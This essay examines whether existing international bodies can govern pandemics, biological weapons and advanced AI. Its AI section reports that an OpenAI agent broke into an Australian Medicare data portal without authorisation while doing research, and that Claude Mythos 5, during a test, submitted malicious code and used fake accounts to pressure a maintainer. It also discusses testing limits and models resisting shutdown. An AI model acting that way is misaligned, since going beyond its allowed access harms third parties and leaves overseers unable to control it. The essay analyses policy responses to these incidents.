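President Trump announced on his first day in office, in January 2025, that the United States would leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. He accused the organisation of mishandling the pandemic, giving in to political pressure and charging the United States far more than China. The panel's account partly supports the first complaint, but it also shows that national governments caused the longest delay.

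The United States had been the largest donor, giving about 1.3 billion dollars across 2022 and 2023, around a sixth of the WHO's income. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that in May 2025 the members agreed to raise their compulsory fees by 20 per cent. This did not fill the gap. The members also cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars, and the WHO set out to reduce its staff by nearly a quarter.

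Disease surveillance suffered as well. In January 2025, the Trump administration ordered scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, to stop working with the WHO. Two months later, the WHO warned that its network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories, which only the United States had funded, might close. It is too early to know how many outbreaks health agencies will find late as a result, and the number will be hard to estimate because weaker surveillance also leaves fewer records of what was missed.

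### The Pandemic Agreement

The remaining members have tried to fill gaps in the regulations with a new treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiations, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The regulations deal mainly with alerts, whereas the agreement also covers prevention, research and the supply of medical products. Countries that join would have to plan how to stop diseases passing from animals to people, and attach conditions to public research money so that poorer countries can get the resulting products.

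Many of these duties are weak. In the text published by WHO (2025), governments need to act only "subject to the availability of resources" or "as appropriate", and companies share technology only on terms they have agreed to. The agreement requires governments to manage laboratory risks through training and safe practices, but it provides no inspectors to check that they do.

The agreement also denies the WHO "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws and policies, in a clause quoted by Gript, an Irish news site. The WHO could not ban travellers, require vaccination or impose a lockdown. There is a good democratic case for this clause, because voters can remove a government that orders a lockdown but not the WHO's director-general. The drawback is that, even if the agreement had been in force in February 2020, it could not have forced any government to act.

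The pandemic agreement does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign it until they have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens, the viruses and other microbes that cause disease. It then needs 60 ratifications, which could take years (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*). Adopting the annex first protects the bargaining position of developing countries. If the rest of the agreement took effect first, developing countries would already have promised better surveillance, and rich countries would have less reason to offer anything in return for the results.

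### Pathogens in return for vaccines

Vaccine developers need samples of a new virus or its genetic sequence, and these often come from countries that cannot make vaccines. Article 12 of the agreement would give those countries access to vaccines in exchange for sharing samples and sequences. Under the terms reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would aim to supply the WHO with 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them in a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and sell the rest at an affordable price. The WHO would distribute the products according to need.

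This could be a large amount. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so 20 per cent would have been 2.2 billion. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, delivered fewer than a billion that year. But reaching 2.2 billion would have required every manufacturer to take part, and the agreement does not oblige any company to do so.

Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before receiving samples or sequences. These countries have good reason to distrust promises. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories, because an Australian company had used an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to get. At the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while rich countries were giving third doses.

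The African countries negotiate as a group and have proposed a "federated model", in which samples and data stay under the control of the country or region they came from. To use them, a company would accept the conditions of that country or region and sign a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Pakistan argued in November 2026 that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

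Richer countries care most about speed. Many of them want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The European Union fears that a government might find such a pathogen and not report it because nobody is ill yet. Other countries reply that a virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate danger to people, so governments should be able to assess the risk before reporting it. They are also reluctant to share material from early outbreaks if companies owe them nothing until there is a full pandemic.

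Open data has a strong record too. Vaccine designers began work on COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genetic sequence appearing online, without waiting for samples or contracts. The EU informally suggested both an open and a closed route to data, with binding obligations only on companies that use the closed route. Developing countries see this as a way for companies to opt out of sharing benefits (Medicines Law & Policy, *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations*, 2026).

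James Love, who runs Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, shares the developing countries' goal but criticises the contract system. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that withholding pathogens gives countries little leverage, because companies can get them elsewhere. Suppose ten countries have the same virus, and each has a 20 per cent chance of supplying it without a contract. If these chances are independent, a company can avoid the contract with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The ten countries' bargaining power is a weakest-link good, because one country supplying the virus without a contract is enough to undermine it. The United States is already making health deals with individual African countries, which could give companies a way to avoid the contract.

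Love proposes that governments demand the benefits when they authorise and buy vaccines, because companies cannot avoid that step. This looks more enforceable and would leave scientists free to share data. However, the most valuable markets are in rich countries. In an emergency, poorer countries would therefore depend on foreign regulators to enforce their share when those regulators' own citizens also want the doses. Developing countries can reasonably prefer a contract they helped to write, even if some companies escape it.

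The negotiations have been slow. The draft of late April 2026 had 17 pages and 450 pairs of brackets marking disputed text. On 1 May the negotiators asked for up to another year (WHO, 2026). By September they were closer to agreeing on the order of steps after a country finds a pathogen, starting with a risk assessment and a notice to the WHO, but not on whether those steps would be legally required. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

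Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who returned in November to help lead the negotiations, warned that people who understand them leave when talks run long. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) also quotes Ethiopia's former health minister, Lia Tadesse, who said that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts while African countries often sent only one or two. Small delegations have reason to resist being rushed.

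### A weapons ban without inspectors

All of these arrangements assume that governments want to stop outbreaks, but some governments might want to cause them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, addresses this risk by forbidding its members, now nearly all the world's states, to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. But it has no inspectors. Its secretariat had three permanent staff for most of its history, and members agreed to add a fourth in 2022. By comparison, the IAEA employs about 2,500 people.

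A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint. In 2022 it accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and the Council voted down its proposal for an inquiry.

The Soviet Union's violations showed that the ban could do little against a state determined to cheat. The country helped write the convention, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the convention gave nobody a right to visit the site. The outside world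 learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths.

From 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept routine visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

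The first of these arguments is serious. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing material because uranium does not multiply. Bacteria can double in less than an hour, so a cheat can grow a stockpile from a sample too small to notice. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Suppose one laboratory in 1,000 is illegal, and a visit raises suspicion about half of illegal laboratories and about 2 per cent of innocent ones. Inspectors who visited 1,000 laboratories would then suspect about 20 innocent ones and have only an even chance of suspecting the illegal one.

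Repeated visits are more likely to expose an illegal laboratory than a single visit. If each visit had only a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and the visits were independent, twenty visits would expose it with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A skilled cheat could make the real figure much lower by learning what inspectors look for. But an enormous programme like the Soviet one would have been harder to hide from regular visitors than a small team in a single building. The protocol would probably have deterred large state programmes better than small ones, so inspections could still be worth having even if expectations of them should be modest.

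We do not know how well the Biological Weapons Convention's ban works. No government now admits to having biological weapons, and even the Soviet Union hid its programme rather than defend it. This suggests the ban carries some moral weight. But the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping secret programmes, which both deny, and the convention provides no way to settle such disputes.

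Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are trying again to strengthen it. A working group set up in 2022 is preparing recommendations on seven subjects, including verification and a permanent system for reviewing new science. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress on the science reviews in August but remained divided over trade in biological materials and equipment. Some states want to make this trade easier for peaceful uses, while others want to be able to restrict it.

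The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and had five working days to finish its report for a conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

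### Why smallpox was different

Rival states have cooperated against disease with far better results. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a global smallpox eradication campaign at the WHO, and it went on to donate more than a billion doses of vaccine. In 1967 smallpox was still infecting more than 10 million people a year and killing about 2 million. An intensified campaign began that year, led by an American doctor, Donald Henderson, after the WHO's members had approved its budget by only two votes. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

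The biology of smallpox made it much easier to eradicate. It infected only people, so it could not return from an animal host. Patients usually became infectious only once they were ill, and their rash was easy to recognise. The vaccine gave long protection, and freeze-drying kept it stable in hot climates. None of this is true of COVID-19, which people can spread before they have symptoms and which also infects animals.

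The campaign also found a way to avoid vaccinating everyone. If each patient infects R others in a population without immunity, vaccinators have to protect about 1 − 1/R of the population to stop the disease from spreading. With an R of 5, that is 80 per cent, which was hard to reach in countries with few roads or clinics. Instead, teams looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. In eastern Nigeria, this stopped transmission with fewer than half of the people vaccinated.

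The politics were favourable too. Both superpowers gained because eradication let them stop vaccinating, and neither had to reveal a military secret or give up a weapon. The campaign cost about 300 million dollars, and everyone could see whether it was working by counting cases. Governments kept their authority because the WHO provided advice, vaccine and coordination, while most of the workers belonged to national health services. In parts of South Asia, however, workers vaccinated some people by force.

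While Soviet factories were making vaccine for the smallpox eradication campaign, Soviet military scientists were developing the virus as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the weapons programme, later said that the country had stockpiled tonnes of it. The government kept its agreement to eradicate smallpox because it wanted the disease gone from its own territory, but it broke the ban on biological weapons because it also wanted a weapon that its rivals might not have.

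Two laboratories still officially hold live smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Both countries agreed to let WHO teams inspect the laboratories regularly, which shows that rivals can open sensitive laboratories to outsiders when only a couple of sites are involved and everyone knows what they contain. The United States has now left the WHO, so further inspections of the American laboratory depend on whether the country is still willing to admit WHO teams.

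## Can existing bodies manage advanced AI?

The WHO can list the places that hold official stocks of smallpox virus, but nobody could make such a list for advanced AI. A trained model is a large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it.

Nuclear inspectors' method of accounting for material would also fail to detect the copying of a model, because the original stays in place. Pathogens multiply too, but growing them takes a laboratory and some skill. By contrast, a one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes just over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The specialised chips that run models are easier to count, but a count does not show what the chips are being used for.

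Governments built the first nuclear weapons and ran the largest biological weapons programmes, but private companies build the leading AI models. Officials therefore learn what a new model can do mainly from the company that made it, and have little time to react. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed one. If that gap holds, a government that keeps a dangerous ability off the market gains a few months before the ability appears in a downloadable model, which nobody can recall once it is released.

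The governments with the most authority over AI also want to win with it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and rejected global control of the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). Nuclear-armed states had the same conflict of interest when they wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty and left their own arsenals out of its inspections. But they agreed that other countries should not have the weapons, whereas American and Chinese companies are trying to supply AI to everyone.

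### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

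OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian institute, it turned to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

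The damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been affected. Like a small disease outbreak, the case is most useful as a test of how quickly warnings spread.

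| Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Length | Who could have acted sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not recorded the breach | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia had the warning, but the prime minister's office did not | 9 days | Australian agencies |

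OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. Its security team found the breach only when reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, the agency OpenAI had broken into, learned of the breach from OpenAI's email, so neither raised an alarm for twelve weeks.

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and nobody opened it for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that his colleagues had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach technical staff. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon accepted, in retrospect, that the company should have gone directly to government officials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said its models had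 accessed more than one government website without authorisation.

Australia's delay had a different cause. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking but none for this kind of event. Staff were unsure whether the incident was new, so they treated it as a software flaw to fix and did not consider its policy implications early on. British officials made a similar mistake when they planned for a flu pandemic before facing a coronavirus.

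Australia did reasonably well at the last two of the five tasks. Its technicians confirmed the flaw within five days of the email and began to close it, and there was little to recover from. But Australia had no part in restraining the agent, did not detect the intrusion, and could check OpenAI's account only against its own server and whatever evidence OpenAI chose to supply.

### Did anyone have a duty to tell Australia?

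Existing bodies probably cannot manage advanced AI, at least under the laws that deal most directly with such events. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report an "eligible data breach", in which someone obtains personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's guide, likewise treats the duty to give details as depending on such a breach. By OpenAI's account, there was none. Even if there had been, the main duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data and did not know about the incident. Australia's rules for critical infrastructure also put the duty to report on the operator of the damaged system, because legislators wrote these laws for intruders who do not normally report themselves.

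Newer laws put the duty to report on the AI developer, but they would not clearly have covered this case either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in at a statistics portal would not easily fit that definition. Reports under these laws go to authorities in Sacramento and Brussels, and neither law entitles the Australian government to be told about them.

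International law would not have filled the gap. The International Law Commission's draft articles would not have applied, because the harm was too small and not clearly physical. Even if they had, any duty to warn would have fallen on the American government, not on OpenAI.

A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 15 days of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks sooner. A 72-hour limit would have saved 26 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed. The 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations has the same weakness. A duty to monitor agents as they work would have shortened the delay more than a duty to notify, though Australia needs both.

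Australia plans to impose such duties through a regulator, announced on 10 November, that could fine AI companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Such an offence would address a difficulty with hacking laws, which usually require a guilty state of mind, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to break in.

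Enforcement will be harder, because the company's models, staff and records are mostly in the United States. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both declined to send executives to an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and appeared before another committee five days later. Both have a reason to cooperate, because they have customers to lose in Australia. The Australian review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in the country, explicitly to gain leverage over them. That might work, but a government that has sought a company's investment may be slower to punish it.

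### What Washington can do quickly

The American government has shown that it can stop a model within days. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Although the order says that it creates no licensing requirement, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, argues that the government's actions amount to licensing in practice.

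The Commerce Department already had the legal power to do this, and the company was within its jurisdiction, so the department acted without waiting for a new law. No international body could have done the same. The case is the best evidence that an existing security apparatus can restrain frontier AI.

In the same episode, the agent broke into the Medicare portal on 18 June, American time, six days after the government had acted against Anthropic. Checks before release could not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI had not released the agent and was still using it for training and evaluation. Such checks assume that a model is harmless while it stays inside the company, which is no longer true of agents with internet access.

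Other countries also have little way of knowing what the American checks cover. In early November the administration was refusing to publish information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), from the technology news site The Information. Keeping some test results secret is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model attacked a network would help people attack networks. But a foreign government cannot rely on a test if it does not know who carried it out or what would count as failing. The framework also rests on an executive order, so the president can change it as quickly as he created it.

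Congress could give the system a firmer basis in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, arrange for models to be tested and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

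| Proposal | Main difference | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Creates a regulator that can block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Approval at release comes after internal use has begun |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

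The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the Medicare problem, because evaluators inside a company could watch what it does with unreleased agents. Its liability rule might also help foreign victims, if American courts let them sue. But most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which is a long time in this industry. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, that would be the end of 2028. The Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, are more likely than the outgoing majority to pass a law like this, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

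### What the AI security institutes can test

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments under the country's new rules. Most of these institutes belong to an international network that compares testing methods, but China is not a member.

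The institutes have done most for detection. They employ people who can find a model's dangerous abilities without relying on the developer's word, which few other parts of government can do. But they usually depend on companies for access to the models.

Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one run out of ten million. An institute that runs it 10,000 times has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no harm, while a company that runs it two billion times should expect about 200 incidents. Good testers do better than this because they create situations in which a model is more likely to cause harm. But they can only create situations they have thought of, and few people would have thought of a research task about medical spending.

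A test can itself cause an incident. In July 2026 the British institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses face the same difficulty, and have spent decades working out how to contain them.

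### Chinese oversight

China's government has more direct power over its companies than the American government does. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to register their services, and to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. These rules grew out of China's control of online content, and one of their main purposes is to restrict politically sensitive answers. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so, like the American framework, they don't cover models used only inside the organisation that developed them.

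Chinese officials have recently shown more concern about losing control of AI. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the Chinese outlet ifeng, reports that in November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. If those standards cover training, they could cover more than pre-release checks do. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that rapid self-improvement could threaten human survival.

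It is too early to say how far this will change what Chinese companies do. Their best models are available to download, which spreads the benefits widely and lets outside researchers examine them. But although the Chinese government could order a company to stop offering a model, it could not retrieve the copies already downloaded. Foreign governments cannot check from outside whether Chinese laboratories follow the rules, just as China cannot check what OpenAI does internally.

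### A year of declarations

Since neither power can supervise the other's companies, other states have turned to diplomacy. The General Assembly created two permanent UN bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report calling for guardrails.

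On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

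| Initiative | Is it binding? | Who is absent? | What could outsiders verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No; they report and discuss | Few states, but the United States opposed the panel's appointment | The panel's published evidence |
| Call for Control | No; it asks states to "explore" an institution | The United States and China; Britain, France and Japan were not on the list of 21 September | Whether governments open negotiations |
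| Singapore's suggestion | Not unless states write and ratify a treaty | It has no parties yet | Nothing until there is a text |
| Paris declaration | No; it records political commitments | The United States, China and Google | Published test results, but not most internal use |

The UN bodies have the widest membership but the least power. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue. But member states will not have a chance to give the two bodies a role in drafting norms until they review the bodies' mandates in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

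The Security Council has stronger powers, on paper, to restrict AI. It met to discuss AI on 23 September, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, due to brief it. But a discussion creates no obligations, and the United States and China could each veto any decision to restrict frontier AI, which would affect them most.

The Call for Control had 22 signatories on the day of publication, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They call for compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model passes an agreed level of ability. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes this as a demand for binding international oversight, but the signatories only invite UN members to explore the idea. The text also does not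 define the agreed level, which matters because uncertainty about a threshold can weaken cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Contributions collapsed when the players did not know where the danger point lay, even though they all wanted to avoid the disaster.

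Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a halt, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He would prefer shared rules, and named the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications, as possible models for an institution. A framework convention sets out general principles first and leaves binding limits to later agreements. This makes it easier for states to join, but the limits can be slow to follow. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005. The ozone treaties took only four years, from 1985 to 1989. Even on the faster timetable, the first limits on AI would take effect in about 2030.

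States already have one binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security.

The Paris declaration is the most detailed of these texts, and the only one that companies signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". That phrase covers the circumstances of the Medicare breach, which neither the American framework nor the Chinese rules clearly cover. The governments recognised that law is needed on who pays when harm crosses a border.

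The declaration is weaker on what happens after an incident. Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If the declaration had been in force in June, OpenAI could have taken three months to tell Australia without clearly breaking it. The declaration also qualifies developers' support for outside evaluation, which applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Australia did not sign the declaration in Paris, though it had signed the Call for Control. Only five countries signed both (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway).

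The last large meeting of the year was a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's transport ministry summed up the summit's main message as a call for human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits. The minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control. This suggests that support for the idea is spreading, but such a message creates no duty that others could verify and does not commit the United States or China to anything.

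An agreement between the United States and China would do more than any of these declarations, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. The two governments have taken small steps. Both signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment is legally binding, and the second would be almost impossible to verify because no country will show a rival the software in its nuclear command system.

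In September 2026, Garekar described efforts to set up an American–Chinese dialogue on AI safety as nascent. The two governments could start by promising to warn each other when an AI agent gets out of control. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal had entered a Chinese military network instead, officers there might have taken it for an American attack. A quick, believable explanation would benefit both sides, and neither would have to slow its companies down or let inspectors in. But a government could give that explanation only if it knew what its companies' agents were doing.

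### The case for national rules and resilience

Some specialists think governments should focus less on global agreements and more on what they can do at home. They have a good case, because a few countries host all the leading developers, and their governments already have courts, police and export controls. As the earlier calculations showed, when one actor causes most of a risk, that actor can remove most of it alone. American regulation would protect Australians too, even without a treaty. Voters can also remove a government that regulates badly. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents, and leave national governments to deal with whatever they can handle.

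Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies asking for new regulation may not know how far existing law covers them, and that they have largely ignored cybersecurity rules that apply to their work. If she is right, governments could make some progress by enforcing the laws they already have.

Another advantage of resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, is that a government can build it without anyone else's permission. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, the Australian government's advice to its agencies, predicts a "vulnerability storm" as AI makes old weaknesses easier to exploit. The remedies are familiar, such as replacing outdated systems and installing updates promptly. The same advice says agencies do not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according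 to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The later review does call for them to use AI more in defence. In October, researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language, and Australia took several government websites offline to repair them. A well-defended server keeps out criminals and foreign spies as well as stray AI agents, so the money is not wasted if the worst predictions about AI prove false.

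Mengesha adds that prevention will sometimes fail, however good it is. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous episodes, and 100 such episodes occur independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Companies' safety policies deal mostly with when to hold a model back, and much less with what everyone should do after a failure. Mengesha wants companies, cloud providers and public agencies to file plans in advance, stating what they would do in a given emergency and what would trigger those actions. With such a plan, OpenAI might have known whom to call in Canberra, and Services Australia would have known who else to inform.

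### Why that may be too little

Resilience works best against hazards that resemble ordinary ones. Agencies can patch a server in days, but a new virus designed with AI's help would spread while laboratories were still developing a vaccine. If a system resisted being shut down and copied itself to other computers, a government might have to find every copy, including those abroad. The Australian advice also warns that AI is cutting the time attackers need from days to hours, which is less than the day and a half Services Australia took to open an email.

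Mengesha favours resilience but expects governments and companies to provide too little of it, because it is a public good whose costs fall on whoever delays a product or pays for idle emergency capacity. Health agencies and nuclear operators learned to coordinate over decades, partly from accidents, and institutions may not get that much practice with AI. AI incidents are also harder to classify. Health agencies can count the cases in an outbreak, but no existing category fits an agent that copies part of itself and then stops.

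National regulation has a different weakness, because the countries most able to restrain AI are also racing each other. When the American government withdrew Anthropic's models, the country bore a commercial cost that its rivals did not. It could do this for 19 days without much harm to its position, but holding back the best models for a year would do more harm if Chinese laboratories carried on. The heads of the companies face the same problem. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for developers to slow down until safety work and oversight catch up, and that the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, support the idea but haven't said how it would work. Even if they mean it, none of them can verify that the others have slowed down.

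Countries without frontier companies have the least influence. They can protect their own servers and set conditions for selling in their markets, and the European Union's market is large enough that companies take its conditions seriously. A country of Australia's size has less bargaining power, and a poorer country has even less. Such countries have to trust American and Chinese officials to consider harm to foreigners when deciding what to allow, but those officials answer to their own governments and will usually know little more than the companies tell them.

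## Which tasks are left undone, and would new institutions do them?

A country that has to trust foreign officials to control foreign AI companies might reasonably want an international agency to do it instead. Advocates of new agencies usually rely on a functional argument, which holds that an institution should exist because a necessary task will otherwise go undone. In full, it has five steps:

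1. The task is necessary for safety.
2. No existing body does it.
3. No existing body can be adapted to do it.
4. A new body could do it.
5. The gain would exceed the cost.

The argument depends on all five steps. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each step, and treats the steps as independent, should be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) confident of the conclusion. Advocates tend to defend step 1 at length and assume the rest, while critics usually attack a later step.

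| Step attacked | Objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can be kept safe in another way | Well-defended servers make stray AI agents less dangerous |
| 2 | Somebody already does the task, perhaps informally | Space agencies track asteroids without a dedicated treaty |
| 3 | An older body only needs more money or a wider mandate | The Biological Weapons Convention has a secretariat of about four people |
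| 4 | States would not join the new body or obey it | The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001 |
| 5 | The new body would cost too much or create dangers of its own | Someone might capture a powerful agency and misuse it |

### Mitrany: start with the task

The political scientist David Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when other writers were drafting constitutions for a world federation. He thought governments should start instead with a task they all needed done, then give an agency the members and powers that task required. A railway authority might cover one continent, while an aviation authority would have to cover the world.

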